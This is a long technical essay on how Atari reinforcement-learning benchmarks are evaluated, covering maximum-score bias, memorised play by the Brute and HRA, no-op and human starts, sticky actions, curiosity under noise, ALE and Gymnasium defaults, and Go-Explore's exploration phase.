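Averaging over the better settings is a milder form of selection than taking the maximum. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) summarises the top 25% of the hyperparameter configurations it evaluated for each Atari game. This depends less on a single lucky result, but some bias can remain. If many settings are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed measurement noise, the top quarter will average about 1.3 standard errors above their true score.

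Agarwal and colleagues measured how much such choices can matter on the Atari 100k benchmark, which gives an agent 100,000 decisions, or two to three hours of play, in each of 26 games. The algorithms they compared included DER, a version of Rainbow adapted to learn from little data. The papers introducing two later algorithms, CURL and SUNRISE, had reported better results than DER's.

CURL's developers evaluated each agent ten times during training and reported the highest score. Lucky test episodes raise this maximum, as do temporary peaks in the agent's ability. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER and CURL 100 times on every game and scored both by their average over 100 episodes after training. DER scored higher, reversing the published ranking. When they scored DER by CURL's procedure instead, its results were far above those CURL's developers had reported, and changing the procedure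 affected scores more than changing the algorithm did.

CURL's published results came from 20 runs, an unusually large number for this benchmark. But each run's score was the highest of ten evaluations, which inflates it, and averaging over more runs only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

SUNRISE's developers tried eight hyperparameter settings with three runs each and took the best setting for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this with DER, using a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect on the agent, and found that the selection could explain much of SUNRISE's advantage.

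They wrote their own version of DER because the original code was not available, and they changed one setting from the published version, the number of decisions over which the algorithm adds up actual rewards before it relies on an estimate. These differences could explain part of DER's lead over CURL under the ordinary procedure, but they do not affect the comparison of DER with itself, where only the scoring changed.

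### When a maximum is the right number

A maximum is useful when nobody knows whether an agent can reach a certain score, because one episode is enough to prove that it can. SOORL's 4,000 points on Pitfall were informative because nearly all earlier agents had failed to score on the game at all. Go-Explore's best episode on Montezuma's Revenge likewise proves that 18 million points is possible. Such a proof applies only to the conditions of that episode, including any help the agent had and any randomness in the game. A maximum also doesn't show which of two algorithms is better, because the one that ran more episodes had more chances to get a high score.

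A maximum score is also useful to people who search for solutions. Someone looking for a bug in a game, or for a recording to train another agent on, needs to find it only once. The amount of searching matters more to them than the mean score, so researchers should report how many episodes and runs it took.

It also makes sense to use the best checkpoint. Anyone who had saved the Centipede agent at 100 million frames would choose it over the one from 200 million. The reported score should then come from retesting that checkpoint under conditions similar to those in which the agent will be used. This reasoning assumes that the agent stops learning once it is in use. If it has to keep learning, a collapse like the one in Centipede is a serious fault, and the best checkpoint's score doesn't show it.

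The same argument seems to justify reporting the best run, since users could train an agent several times and keep the winner, but Agarwal and colleagues reply that doing N runs and choosing one is a different algorithm. A single best-of-N score is only one result from that algorithm, so researchers would have to repeat the whole set of N runs several times to evaluate it properly.

Of the two algorithms above with a mean of 500, one has d = 0.1 and r = 1, and the other has d = 1 and r = 0.1. When researchers retest the best of ten runs, the expected score is about 3,260 for the first algorithm and 500 for the second, a difference that the ordinary mean doesn't show. But any one set of ten runs of the first algorithm will yield either 5,000 or 0, so researchers would have to average over several sets.

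## Memorised play and random starting positions

Averaging over many test episodes reduces the effect of a lucky one, but not the effect of memorisation. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) point out in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent which always takes its highest-rated action will play 100 identical episodes in the deterministic ALE. The mean of those 100 scores is no more informative than any one of them. Researchers often vary the agent's starting position to get different episodes, but the agent can still rely on memorised play.

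### The Brute

The Brute is a program designed to exploit determinism. Its score in Asterix fell by 96% when the game sometimes repeated an action. Bellemare and colleagues introduced it briefly in 2015, and Machado and colleagues later described it in full.

The Brute stores everything it has done as a tree. The root is the start of the game and each branch is an action. Each node stands for the exact sequence of actions and screens since the episode began. Because the game is deterministic, an action taken at a given node always leads to the same result, so the Brute only has to try it once.

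After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the last node to the root and updates the value of every action it took:

value of an action = points just received + value of the best known action at the next node

The algorithm assigns a value of minus infinity to any action it has never tried at a node. The value of any other action is therefore the most points that any episode so far has scored after taking it there.

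Suppose the first episode scores 200 points. In the second, the Brute repeats the same actions until decision 900, where it makes a random choice instead. It has no record of what follows, so it plays at random until the game is over. If the episode ends with 260 points, the Brute follows the new series of actions from then on. If it ends with 150, the Brute returns to the old series.

These random choices are rare, especially at nodes the Brute has visited often. Machado and colleagues give two formulas for the probability of a random choice, which yield 0.7% and 0.07% after 1,000 visits. They reason that single actions matter little in most Atari games, so it is better to extend a few promising routes than to explore every detail.

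The Brute receives the screen but does not interpret it. It treats two histories as unrelated unless they match exactly, even if their screens differ by only one pixel. This makes it very bad at Freeway, where it averaged 1.1 points after 50 million frames, compared with 32.2 for DQN. Once DQN has learned to get the chicken across the road, it can repeat the crossing. The Brute has to find the second crossing from scratch, because being at the same kerb 20 seconds later counts as a new node.

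The Brute did better in some other games. It averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, more than twice DQN's 673, and also won in Asterix, but it lost to DQN in Beam Rider and Seaquest as well as Freeway. The comparison in the 2015 work, which used a different evaluation protocol, was much more favourable. According to Machado and colleagues, the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Both results are remarkable because the program cannot distinguish between objects on the screen.

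If the Brute found a reward once by chance in a sparse-reward game, it would collect that reward in nearly every later episode, so its r would be close to 1 without any skill.

### Recorded levels in Ms. Pac-Man

Memorisation can also be added to an agent that has real skill. One example is HRA, an agent for Ms. Pac-Man described in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017). For each action, HRA separately estimates the reward or danger from every pellet, fruit and ghost in the maze. It then combines the estimates and takes the action with the best total. HRA had more help than most agents, because the researchers extracted the objects' positions from the screen and added a penalty for touching a ghost.

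After 5,000 episodes of training, HRA scored 25,304 points. The human reference score was 15,693, and the best earlier agent had 6,673.

In a final experiment, van Seijen and colleagues had HRA store its sequence of actions whenever it cleared a level without losing a life, and replay that sequence when it came to the same level again. HRA then reached 999,990 points in fewer than 3,000 episodes, compared with the human record of 266,330. Its score was the highest possible, because the counter goes back to 0 at a million.

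Recordings help because they remove the need to succeed many times in a row. Suppose an agent clears each level without losing a life half the time. Its chance of clearing 20 levels in a row is 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. If it can record each success, it needs about two attempts per level, or 40 in all. This works only if replaying one level ends in exactly the state where the next recording begins, as it does in a deterministic game.

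Van Seijen and colleagues presented the experiment as a way to exploit a weakness of the test and wrote that the memory does not generalise. In a 2018 blog post, the researcher Alex Irpan praised the paper's ideas but objected to the headline score. He pointed out that the replay trick accounts for the whole difference between 25,000 points and a million.

### No-op starts

DQN's developers tried to prevent memorised play by starting each episode with a random number of do-nothing actions, or no-ops, before the agent took control. The number is usually between 0 and 30, with every value equally likely. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), most implementations still use a maximum of 30 by default. If each no-op lasts one frame, the longest delay is half a second.

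Even such a short delay can ruin a recording, because enemies and other hazards keep moving while the player does nothing. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that many hazards in Montezuma's Revenge run on a timer. A recorded jump over the skull happens at a fixed moment after the recording starts, so if the recording starts 12 frames late, the skull is 12 frames further along its path and may be where the explorer lands.

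How much a recording's score drops with random starts depends on how precise its timing has to be. Suppose the jump succeeds if the skull is at most two frames ahead of or behind its recorded position. A recording made after 15 no-ops will work after 13 to 17 no-ops, which is five of the 31 possible starts. If the reward is 5,000 points, the recording will average about 800. A longer route has more hazards, and the recording works only from starts that get it past all of them.

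In some games the no-op delay makes no difference. Machado and colleagues report that no-ops have no effect in Freeway. Nagarajan and colleagues note the same about the start of Breakout, where the ball does not appear until the player launches it. Ms. Pac-Man begins with an inactive period that lasts longer than even 30 no-ops, so van Seijen and colleagues call the no-op protocol a "fixed start" in that game. HRA's million points would have counted as valid under this protocol, which was meant to rule out memorised play.

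### Thirty-one recordings

Where no-ops do make a difference, they defeat a single recording, but not a collection of them. The argument has four steps:

1. Between 0 and 30 no-ops give at most 31 different starting states.
2. After the no-ops, the game is deterministic, so a series of actions that once worked from a given start will always work from it.
3. A program can search for a good series from each start separately, as the Brute does from one.
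4. If it can tell which start it has been given, it can play the matching series and get the same score as in a game without no-ops.

The fourth step requires the program to read the screen, but perhaps only once, because the skull's initial position could be enough to identify the start. If two starts look alike, the program can follow either recording until the screens differ, provided that both recordings begin with the same actions. The Brute can already do this because its histories include screens, so different starts lead to different branches of its tree as soon as their screens differ.

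A program would need at most thirty-one recordings. With the two-frame tolerance from the example above, seven would cover every start. If the hazards move in a repeating cycle and nothing else in the game changes, the program would need only one, since it could wait until the screen matched the one where the recording began.

An ordinary learning agent could end up with something like this, because researchers usually use no-ops in training too, so the agent practises from the same starts it will be tested on. If no episode lasts longer than five minutes, a standard run of 200 million frames contains at least 11,000 episodes, or about 360 from each of the 31 starts. This doesn't prove that agents memorise a separate route for each start, but a good no-op score can't rule that out. The Go-Explore paper *First return, then explore* (2020) likewise concludes that no-ops make memorisation harder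 but still possible.

The small number of starts can be useful. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) tested whether agents ever break certain rules of safe play, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault. Their agents took no random actions, so they could cover every case by playing each game from 30 starts, with 0 to 29 no-ops. They checked 43 rules for each of seven trained agents. In most cases, an agent either kept the rule from all 30 starts or broke it from all 30. Giacobbe and colleagues concluded that their rules are insensitive to random noise. It may instead be that 30 no-op starts often amount to nearly the same test.

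Drawing the starts at random is also wasteful for an agent that takes no random actions. Thirty test episodes would cover only about 19 of the 31 starts on average, and the other episodes would be exact repeats. Playing once from each start would give the agent's mean with no sampling error.

Many published no-op scores come from a harder test than this, because the agents also took occasional random actions during testing. This randomness can disrupt a memorised sequence of actions at any point in the episode. Tests reported as "no-op starts" can therefore differ in how much memorisation they allow, depending on whether the agent kept a small probability ε of acting randomly.

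### Human starts

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a more demanding protocol to test how well agents cope with situations they may not have trained on. For each game, the protocol uses 100 random positions from a human professional's play. The agent takes over from each position and plays until the game ends or 30 minutes have passed, including the time the human had already played. Its score is the average number of points it earns after taking over.

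No-op starts delay the agent by at most a moment, so it always begins at the opening of the game. Human starts can place it in the middle of a level, with half the pellets gone and the ghosts in an arrangement that its own play would never have produced. A recording of the opening is useless there, and so is a policy that has learned which button to press at each screen along one path, because most human-start screens are not on that path.

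Machado and colleagues judge that methods like the Brute still do well under both protocols, because the game remains deterministic after the start. With human starts, this depends on whether the program can practise from the same 100 positions, which would take 100 recordings instead of the 31 needed for no-op starts. If researchers reserve the positions for the test, as the purpose of the protocol requires, a program that relies only on recordings will have none for those positions. Both protocols use a finite list of starts, but agents normally train on the no-op starts.

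Machado and colleagues note that it may be difficult to choose human starts that are meaningful and free of the researchers' bias. Scores from different starting positions also aren't comparable. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so an agent that starts with 15 points can add only six. Averaging over 100 starts mixes episodes with different maximum scores.

The starting position may also come after the easiest points have been collected. In Ms. Pac-Man, random play averages 308 points from the fixed start and only 198 from human starts. Random play doesn't depend on familiar positions, so some of the drop in a trained agent's score may likewise have nothing to do with unfamiliar ones. In a sparse-reward game, a human start can instead help the agent. If the human has already climbed down the ladders and jumped over the skull, the agent may be a few steps from a reward that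 it would never have found itself.

Nagarajan and colleagues avoided some of these problems in their own experiments on Breakout. They generated 100 starting positions with fixed series of a few dozen actions and checked that none left the agent in a hopeless position. This method requires no human player and keeps every start near the beginning of the game. But there are still only 100 starts, each followed by a deterministic game, and a few dozen random actions would not take the agent far in Montezuma's Revenge.

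### The same agents under both protocols

Nair and colleagues tested DQN and their own agent, Gorila, with both kinds of start. Gorila is a version of DQN that runs on many machines, with 100 copies playing at once. These are the mean scores in three games with rare rewards, and in Asterix for comparison:

| Game | Start | Random play | Human reference | DQN | Gorila |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | No-op | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 4 |
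| Montezuma's Revenge | Human | 25 | 4,182 | 50 | 84 |
| Venture | No-op | 0 | 1,188 | 380 | 1,245 |
| Venture | Human | 18 | 1,039 | 54 | 523 |
| Private Eye | No-op | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 749 |
| Private Eye | Human | 663 | 64,169 | 298 | 2,599 |
| Asterix | No-op | 210 | 8,503 | 6,012 | 6,433 |
| Asterix | Human | 165 | 7,536 | 125 | 3,325 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, Gorila and random play all scored higher when started from points in a human's game, which was supposed to be the harder test. Random play cannot have learned anything, so its 25 points almost certainly come from starts where the human had left the explorer close to a reward. DQN's 50 points are therefore no evidence that it could find the first key, which it never did from the normal opening. Gorila's 84 points are somewhat better evidence of skill in later parts of the game, but that score is only 1.4% of the way from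 random play to the human reference.

Private Eye shows how much the choice of start can matter. Random play scored 27 times as much from human starts as from no-op starts. DQN's score fell from 1,788 points to below that of random play when it began from human starts, which suggests that it had depended on a familiar opening. DQN outscored Gorila from no-op starts but scored less than it from human starts, so a paper that used only one protocol could have ranked either agent higher.

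In Venture, DQN's score fell from 32% to less than 4% when games started from positions other than the opening, and Gorila's fell from 105% to 49%, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human reference is 100%. Both agents had evidently learned something that worked best from the opening, but much more of Gorila's ability carried over to other positions. DQN's figure needs some caution because its original results came from a single run per game, while Nair and colleagues averaged five runs of Gorila.

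The largest drop in the table is in Asterix, a game with frequent rewards. DQN scored 6,012 points from no-op starts and 125 from human starts, again less than random play. Any extra difficulty in later stages of the game would not alone explain the drop, because the human reference score fell by only 11%. A no-op score can therefore greatly overstate an agent's skill even where exploration luck plays little part.

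DQN scored at least as well as random play in all 49 games with no-op starts, but scored below random play in seven of them with human starts. Gorila beat DQN in 31 games with no-op starts and in 41 with human starts. Nair and colleagues took this as a sign that Gorila generalises better, and suggest that its 100 parallel players let it see many more situations in training.

The two protocols also had different time limits. No-op episodes ended after five minutes, while episodes with human starts could last up to 30 minutes, minus the time the human had already played. Gorila's score in Atlantis rose from about 100,000 with no-op starts to 629,000 with human starts, and the longer limit may be part of the reason. For agents that survive a long time, the extra time would hide some of the loss from unfamiliar positions.

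No-ops have no effect in Ms. Pac-Man, so scores there can be compared between one fixed start and 100 varied human starts. Van Seijen and colleagues collected the scores of five earlier learning agents, including DQN and Gorila. These scores were 61% to 72% lower with human starts, while the score for random play was 36% lower and the human reference score was 2% lower. HRA without its memory for levels fell by only 6%, from 25,304 to 23,770. So real skill accounted for roughly 25,000 of the full HRA's 1 million points, and the recordings supplied the other 975,000.

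### What a good score rules out

If no-ops change the game, an agent with a good no-op score cannot be blindly playing a single recording. It could still be looking at the skull once and then playing from memory, rather than watching it all the way. Training with up to 30 no-ops and testing with 31 to 60 would help distinguish these two behaviours. An agent that responds to the skull should do about as well after 45 no-ops as after 15. An agent that had memorised one recording for each of the 31 training starts would have none for the new starts, although it could still succeed if waiting brought the hazards back to a familiar position.

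A good score from human starts is stronger evidence of closed-loop play, as long as the agent has not trained from those positions and clearly beats random play from the same ones. But it doesn't establish whether the agent could have reached those positions itself. An agent might handle the later rooms of Montezuma's Revenge well and still never find the first key. A low score is ambiguous too, because an agent can be fully reliable along its own route and still fail from positions off that route.

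Under both protocols, there is no randomness once the agent has control. Every button press takes effect on the intended frame, so a route that would fail if one jump came a frame late can still earn a full score from every start.

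## Sticky actions

Sticky actions add randomness after the agent has taken control. At every frame, there is a fixed probability that the ALE repeats the action it executed in the previous frame instead of executing the one the agent chose. A button press can therefore take effect late at any point in an episode. A recorded sequence of actions can't adjust for these delays because they are unpredictable.

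Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a standard rule for both training and testing. They wanted a disturbance that would expose memorised play without making the games harder for other agents. If s is the stickiness, the ALE executes

- the chosen action with probability 1 − s
- the previously executed action with probability s

The usual value of s is 0.25. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the ALE, states in its *Environment Specifications* that this is the highest value at which human testers noticed no delay in the controls.

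### How late a button press can be

Suppose the explorer in Montezuma's Revenge is walking right and the agent chooses to jump. With a frame skip of four, that choice applies for four frames. In the first frame, the ALE has a 25% chance of repeating "right" instead. If it does, it has another 25% chance of repeating "right" in the second frame. Suppose it executes the jump in the second frame. The previous action is now "jump", so repeating it in the third and fourth frames changes nothing. The ALE has executed right, jump, jump, jump, and the explorer jumps one frame late.

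For the jump to start exactly k frames late, the ALE has to repeat the old action k times in a row and then execute the new one. Each frame has its own random draw, so the probabilities multiply:

probability of a delay of exactly k frames = s<sup>k</sup>(1 − s)

With s at 0.25, 75% of new actions start on time, 19% start one frame late, 5% two frames late and just over 1% three frames late. The average delay is s/(1 − s), or a third of a frame. The 2017 version of the paper by Machado and colleagues gives the probability of a k-frame delay as (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>s instead of s<sup>k</sup>(1 − s), an error that the journal version corrects. Under the 2017 formula, only 25% of new actions would start on time and the average delay would be three frames.

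In one case out of 256 (0.25<sup>4</sup>), the ALE repeats the old action for all four frames. The jump can then happen only if the agent chooses it again at its next decision. An agent that changed its action at every decision would lose an action this way about every 17 seconds of play.

### Recordings with exact and loose timing

Suppose a recording contains 20 changes of action, and each must take effect on an exact frame. With sticky actions, the recording succeeds with probability 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%. Now suppose another recording contains 100 changes, each of which can come up to three frames late without harm. A change then fails only if the ALE repeats the old action four times in a row, so the recording succeeds with probability (1 − 0.25<sup>4</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or about 68%.

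| Delay each change can tolerate | Success with 20 changes | Success with 100 changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | Practically 0% |
| One frame | 28% | 0.2% |
| Two frames | 73% | 21% |
| Three frames | 92% | 68% |

Sticky actions therefore penalize play that depends on exact timing, but not all open-loop play does. If the reward is 5,000 points, the forgiving recording with 100 changes would average about 3,400 points without using the screen. An agent that holds the joystick in one direction for the whole episode loses no points, because its previous action is always the same as its new one.

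Delays can add up, although the table assumes that each one matters only when it occurs. If the explorer starts walking a frame late and stops on time, it ends up slightly short of its recorded position, and its next jump begins from the wrong place. With s at 0.25, the error in the length of one walk has a standard deviation of 0.94 frames. After 25 walks in the same direction, the total error has a standard deviation of 4.7 frames, unless a wall or other obstacle has put the explorer back in its recorded position. An agent that uses the screen can correct such errors as they arise.

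Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that some games generated random-looking events from the player's own actions. In such a game, one late press could also change what the enemies do long afterwards, and the remaining recorded actions would no longer fit the state of the game.

An agent can defeat no-op starts with a set of recorded action sequences, because there are only 31 possible starts. Recordings are of little use against sticky actions. If an agent changes its action 20 times, and each change can take effect on time or one frame late, the game can unfold in 2<sup>20</sup> ways, or more than a million. However, sticky actions vary only the timing of the agent's actions, and every episode still begins at the same point. An agent may handle late jumps well and still play badly from positions far from its usual route, such as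 those used in human starts.

### The Brute and two learning agents

Machado and colleagues tested the rule on the Brute, which searches for the best fixed series of actions, and on two learning agents, Sarsa(λ) and DQN. They trained each algorithm for 50 million frames on five games, both without sticky actions and with s = 0.25. The scores are means over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over 24 runs for the Brute and Sarsa(λ) and five for DQN. Each cell gives the score without sticky actions, then the score with them.

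| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute had the lowest score in all five games, including the two it had won without them. In Asterix it scored 308 points, not far above the 210 that random play averages from no-op starts. DQN's scores hardly changed, and in two games they rose slightly.

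Sarsa(λ) lost points in every game, including 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. Machado and colleagues concluded that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute, but Sarsa(λ)'s losses in these two games are unlikely to be due to chance. The drop is almost four times its standard error in Asterix and more than seven times in Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, Sarsa(λ) also scored higher than DQN without sticky actions but lower with them.

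This doesn't necessarily mean that Sarsa(λ) had memorised anything, since late actions can lose points for any player, however skilled. Machado and colleagues compared their results on 60 games with earlier published scores and found that both learning agents did worse in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. In Breakout and Pong, an agent that is tracking the ball can still miss it if the paddle moves late.

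The experiment also doesn't show how well the Brute's finished recordings work when replayed with sticky actions, because the Brute had to train with sticky actions too. The same action at the same node of its tree can then lead to different screens, so the Brute keeps reaching nodes it has never visited, where it has no record of what to do. Sticky actions therefore lower its scores by interfering with both the search for a good series of actions and the replay of that series.

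### Agents trained with and without noise

Hausknecht and Stone separated training from testing two years earlier. They used neural networks produced by artificial evolution, which repeatedly selects and modifies the best-scoring networks. One set had evolved in the deterministic games and was known to memorise series of actions. The other had evolved while the software replaced 0.5% of its actions with random ones, or about one every three seconds if the replacement happens frame by frame. The second set scored lower than the first in games where no actions were replaced.

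Hausknecht and Stone then tested both sets of networks on 61 games under three kinds of disturbance. They reasoned that an ideal disturbance would lower the scores of the memorising networks without affecting those of the noise-trained networks.

Hausknecht and Stone first tested no-op starts with up to 499 no-ops (about eight seconds) instead of the usual 30. The memorising networks' scores changed in every game except Pitfall, where they scored 0 either way. The noise-trained networks also did much worse, so the researchers suggested that this disturbance may be too harsh. Because the delays could be so much longer than usual, the result is weak evidence about the ordinary no-op protocol.

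Random actions throughout the episode ruined the memorising networks' performance, even at a rate of 0.5%. Repeating the previous action with some probability, which is effectively the sticky-actions rule, harmed them just as much but barely affected the noise-trained networks. Of the three disturbances, it came closest to the ideal.

This is stronger evidence than the Brute's scores that sticky actions expose memorisation, because the memorising networks had learned without disturbance and could not adapt to it during the test. However, Hausknecht and Stone evaluated each set only once per game and setting. They also combined the games by expressing each score as standard deviations from that game's average, so the results show which disturbance did more harm but not how many points an agent lost.

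### Random actions and random frame skips

Random actions are the most familiar alternative to sticky actions, since epsilon-greedy exploration already uses them. But they can make an agent do something it would never have chosen. In Q\*bert, the player hops between the cubes of a pyramid and loses a life by hopping off the edge. If the software replaces an action with a random one while the character stands on an edge cube, the character may jump to its death, however skilled the agent is.

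Sticky actions can also cause a fall, but Machado and colleagues point out that the agent can guard against it. The ALE only repeats actions that the agent recently chose, so the agent can switch to doing nothing before the character lands. If it switches four frames before landing, the chance that the old action is still being repeated when the character lands is 0.25<sup>4</sup>, or 0.4%.

The agent cannot take this precaution under a random delay. The old action continues until the delay ends, even if the agent has since chosen a different one, and may carry the character over the edge.

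Another alternative is to make each action last for a random number of frames. An early version of Gym, a widely used library of test environments, randomly chose two, three or four. Actions always take effect immediately, but the agent can't tell how long each one will last and can't react until it ends. The random duration also complicates the discounting of later rewards, because the same number of decisions can cover different amounts of game time.

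Random frame skips may disrupt a recording more than sticky actions do. Sticky actions may delay a press, but the next one still comes at its recorded time, whereas random frame skips make the whole recording drift relative to the game's clock. After 70 decisions, roughly the number needed to reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, the elapsed time has a standard deviation of about seven frames. The rolling skull would often not be where it has to be for the recording to work.

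Both kinds of randomness also make bugs harder to exploit. Machado and colleagues mention that a perfectly timed series of actions can trigger a bug in Q\*bert for extra points. Random starting positions don't rule this out, because the game is deterministic once the agent takes over.

### When the reward becomes harder to find

Researchers who follow Machado and colleagues' proposal use sticky actions in both training and testing. This can lower an agent's score without exposing any memorisation, because the agent may never find the reward during training.

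This can happen with curiosity-driven agents, which receive a bonus when they fail to predict what the game does. BYOL-Explore, for example, predicts a compressed description of the coming screens and earns a bonus that grows with its error. In a deterministic game, the bonus for a familiar room shrinks as the predictions improve, so the agent moves on. With sticky actions, some of the prediction error always remains.

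Suppose a jump starts on time with probability 0.75, leading to outcome 1, and starts late with probability 0.25, leading to outcome 0. The best possible prediction is 0.75, and its average squared error is 0.1875 no matter how long the agent trains. An agent that receives a bonus for prediction error could therefore keep collecting it by switching between actions in a room it already knows well. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that stops in front of a television showing random static because it can never predict the next picture.

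Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, developed a version called BYOL-Hindsight to solve this problem. They compare the problem to betting on a six and losing. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but once the player works out that the die showed another number, the loss makes perfect sense and there is nothing more to learn from it.

After each step, BYOL-Hindsight summarizes the part of the outcome that it could not have predicted, such as whether a button press took effect late. It then tries to reconstruct the outcome from the situation, its action and this summary, and earns a bonus mainly for what it still gets wrong. If the summary simply copied the outcome, every outcome would look obvious, so training also pushes the summary to be independent of the situation and the action.

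In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore stopped exploring almost at once when it received only the curiosity bonus, and did only marginally better when it also received the game's points. BYOL-Hindsight reached most of the rooms in both cases. Without sticky actions, the two agents did equally well, so the randomness very probably caused BYOL-Explore's poor results.

Jarrett and colleagues trained each agent only three times, but the difference was large. They report a stickiness of 0.1 for the game Bank Heist and describe the setting for Montezuma's Revenge as similar. If they also used 0.1 there, BYOL-Explore failed even though about 90% of its new actions took effect immediately.

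The metric was the number of different rooms an agent had entered over its whole lifetime, which measures discovery and not whether the agent could reach those rooms again. BYOL-Explore did well without sticky actions and badly with them. The agent that did badly had trained with sticky actions from the start and had hardly any route to memorise, so the difference doesn't show that BYOL-Explore had memorised a route.

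Under the earlier model of discovery and reliability, the two explanations can produce the same score. Suppose that without sticky actions, half of an algorithm's runs discover a 5,000-point reward and their agents earn it in every episode, for a mean of 2,500. With sticky actions, the mean drops to 500. This could happen because half of the runs still find the reward but their agents earn it in only one episode out of five, or because only a tenth of the runs find it and their agents earn it every time. The agents have become less reliable only in the first case.

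A further test without sticky actions could help distinguish an agent that knows the route but sometimes fails because of late presses from one that never found the reward in training. The first should do better when its actions always start on time, while the second will probably still score 0.

### Retests that changed several rules

Retests of well-known agents on many games also show lower scores with sticky actions, but researchers usually changed other rules at the same time. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) retrained Rainbow following the recommendations of Machado and colleagues and compared its scores with human world records in 58 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and the record is 100%. Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20% in the original results to 2.61% in the retest, and its mean fell from 24.1% to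 17.1%.

The change in protocol lowered the median from 4.20 to 2.61, a loss of 38%. In percentage points, that drop is nearly as large as the gap Toromanoff and colleagues found under identical rules between DQN and Rainbow, which adds several years of improvements to DQN.

However, this result doesn't show how much of the drop came from sticky actions, because Toromanoff and colleagues made two other changes. They let training episodes continue after the agent lost a life, and they gave it all 18 actions instead of only those that have an effect in the game. Either change could have lowered Rainbow's score.

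The retest also used the mean score of 100 consecutive training episodes, while the original results came from the best version of the agent found during training. This change would have lowered the reported score even if the agent had been equally good. For most games, the retest was a single run.

Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) had a similar difficulty in *Dopamine* when they compared four agents (DQN, C51, IQN and a simplified Rainbow) under published settings and under Dopamine's default settings, which include sticky actions. None of the published results for these agents used sticky actions.

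Scores in Space Invaders and Seaquest were on very different scales under the published settings and the new ones, and Castro and colleagues attribute most of this to sticky actions. The agents ranked in about the same order under both settings in Space Invaders. In Seaquest, C51 was far ahead under the published settings, but IQN led from early on under the new ones. Sticky actions may therefore affect which algorithm appears best, as well as how well it scores. But the new settings also changed how episodes ended and, for some agents, how much they explored, so it isn't certain that sticky actions caused the change in order.

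### Defaults in current software

The ALE has offered sticky actions since version 0.5.0, which came out in June 2015 according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026). Whether an experiment uses them by default depends on how the researcher loads the game. Most do so through Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, which gives many test environments a common interface. These were the defaults in 2026:

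| Way of loading a game | Default stickiness |
|---|---|
| The ALE directly | 0.25 |
| Gymnasium, names ending in "-v5" | 0.25 |
| Gymnasium, names ending in "NoFrameskip-v4" | 0 |
| AtariVectorEnv, which runs many copies of a game at once | 0 |

Researchers can override each of these values. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page says the v5 versions follow best practice, but calls NoFrameskip-v4 "the most popular environment". It also warns that a stickiness of 0.25 can lower an agent's performance, so anyone comparing training curves should check the setting.

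AtariVectorEnv, the newest of the four, first appeared in April 2025. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* lists the environment's defaults, which include up to 30 no-ops at the start of each episode. A researcher who keeps these defaults gets no-op starts without sticky actions.

A paper that reports a stickiness of 0.25 may not have used the usual rule. Gymnasium has a sticky-action wrapper that works with any environment, and the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_action* shows that the user must choose the probability. The wrapper makes one random draw per decision, so if the game already skips four frames per decision, a repeated action lasts for all four. At a setting of 0.25, a quarter of new actions would then be at least four frames late, compared with 0.4% under the ALE's own rule.

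NoFrameskip-v4 is still popular, which suggests that many experiments in 2025 and 2026 ran without sticky actions, although popularity among users doesn't show how many published papers used it. Even a recently published score may therefore come from a test without sticky actions. The environment's name is a better clue than the publication date, but to determine how late the agent's actions could be, readers need the stated stickiness and frame skip, and where the software applies the repeats.

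## Go-Explore: one result under successive protocols

The choice between no-op starts and sticky actions became a public dispute in November 2018, when researchers at Uber AI Labs announced the Go-Explore algorithm. In *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) reported a mean of 469,209 points and a maximum of over 2 million. They gave the previous record as a mean of 11,347, held by Random Network Distillation (RND). But RND had faced sticky actions, unlike Go-Explore's agents, which had faced only no-op starts. The group retested and retrained its agents several times over the next two years, so we can follow a single algorithm from one protocol to the next.

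### Exploration without a neural network

Go-Explore works in two phases. In the exploration phase, it searches the deterministic game for a high-scoring series of actions. It sorts similar situations into groups called cells and keeps an archive of every cell it has reached, along with the best known route to each. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, usually with a preference for promising ones, such as cells it has rarely visited.
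2. Return to that cell by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to an old cell if the new route has a higher score or is shorter.

This phase uses no neural network. The program uses the screen only to identify which cell it is in, not to choose its next action. In the later version, described in *First return, then explore*, the program takes 100 random actions per visit and repeats the previous action 95% of the time, which carries it further in one direction than independent choices would.

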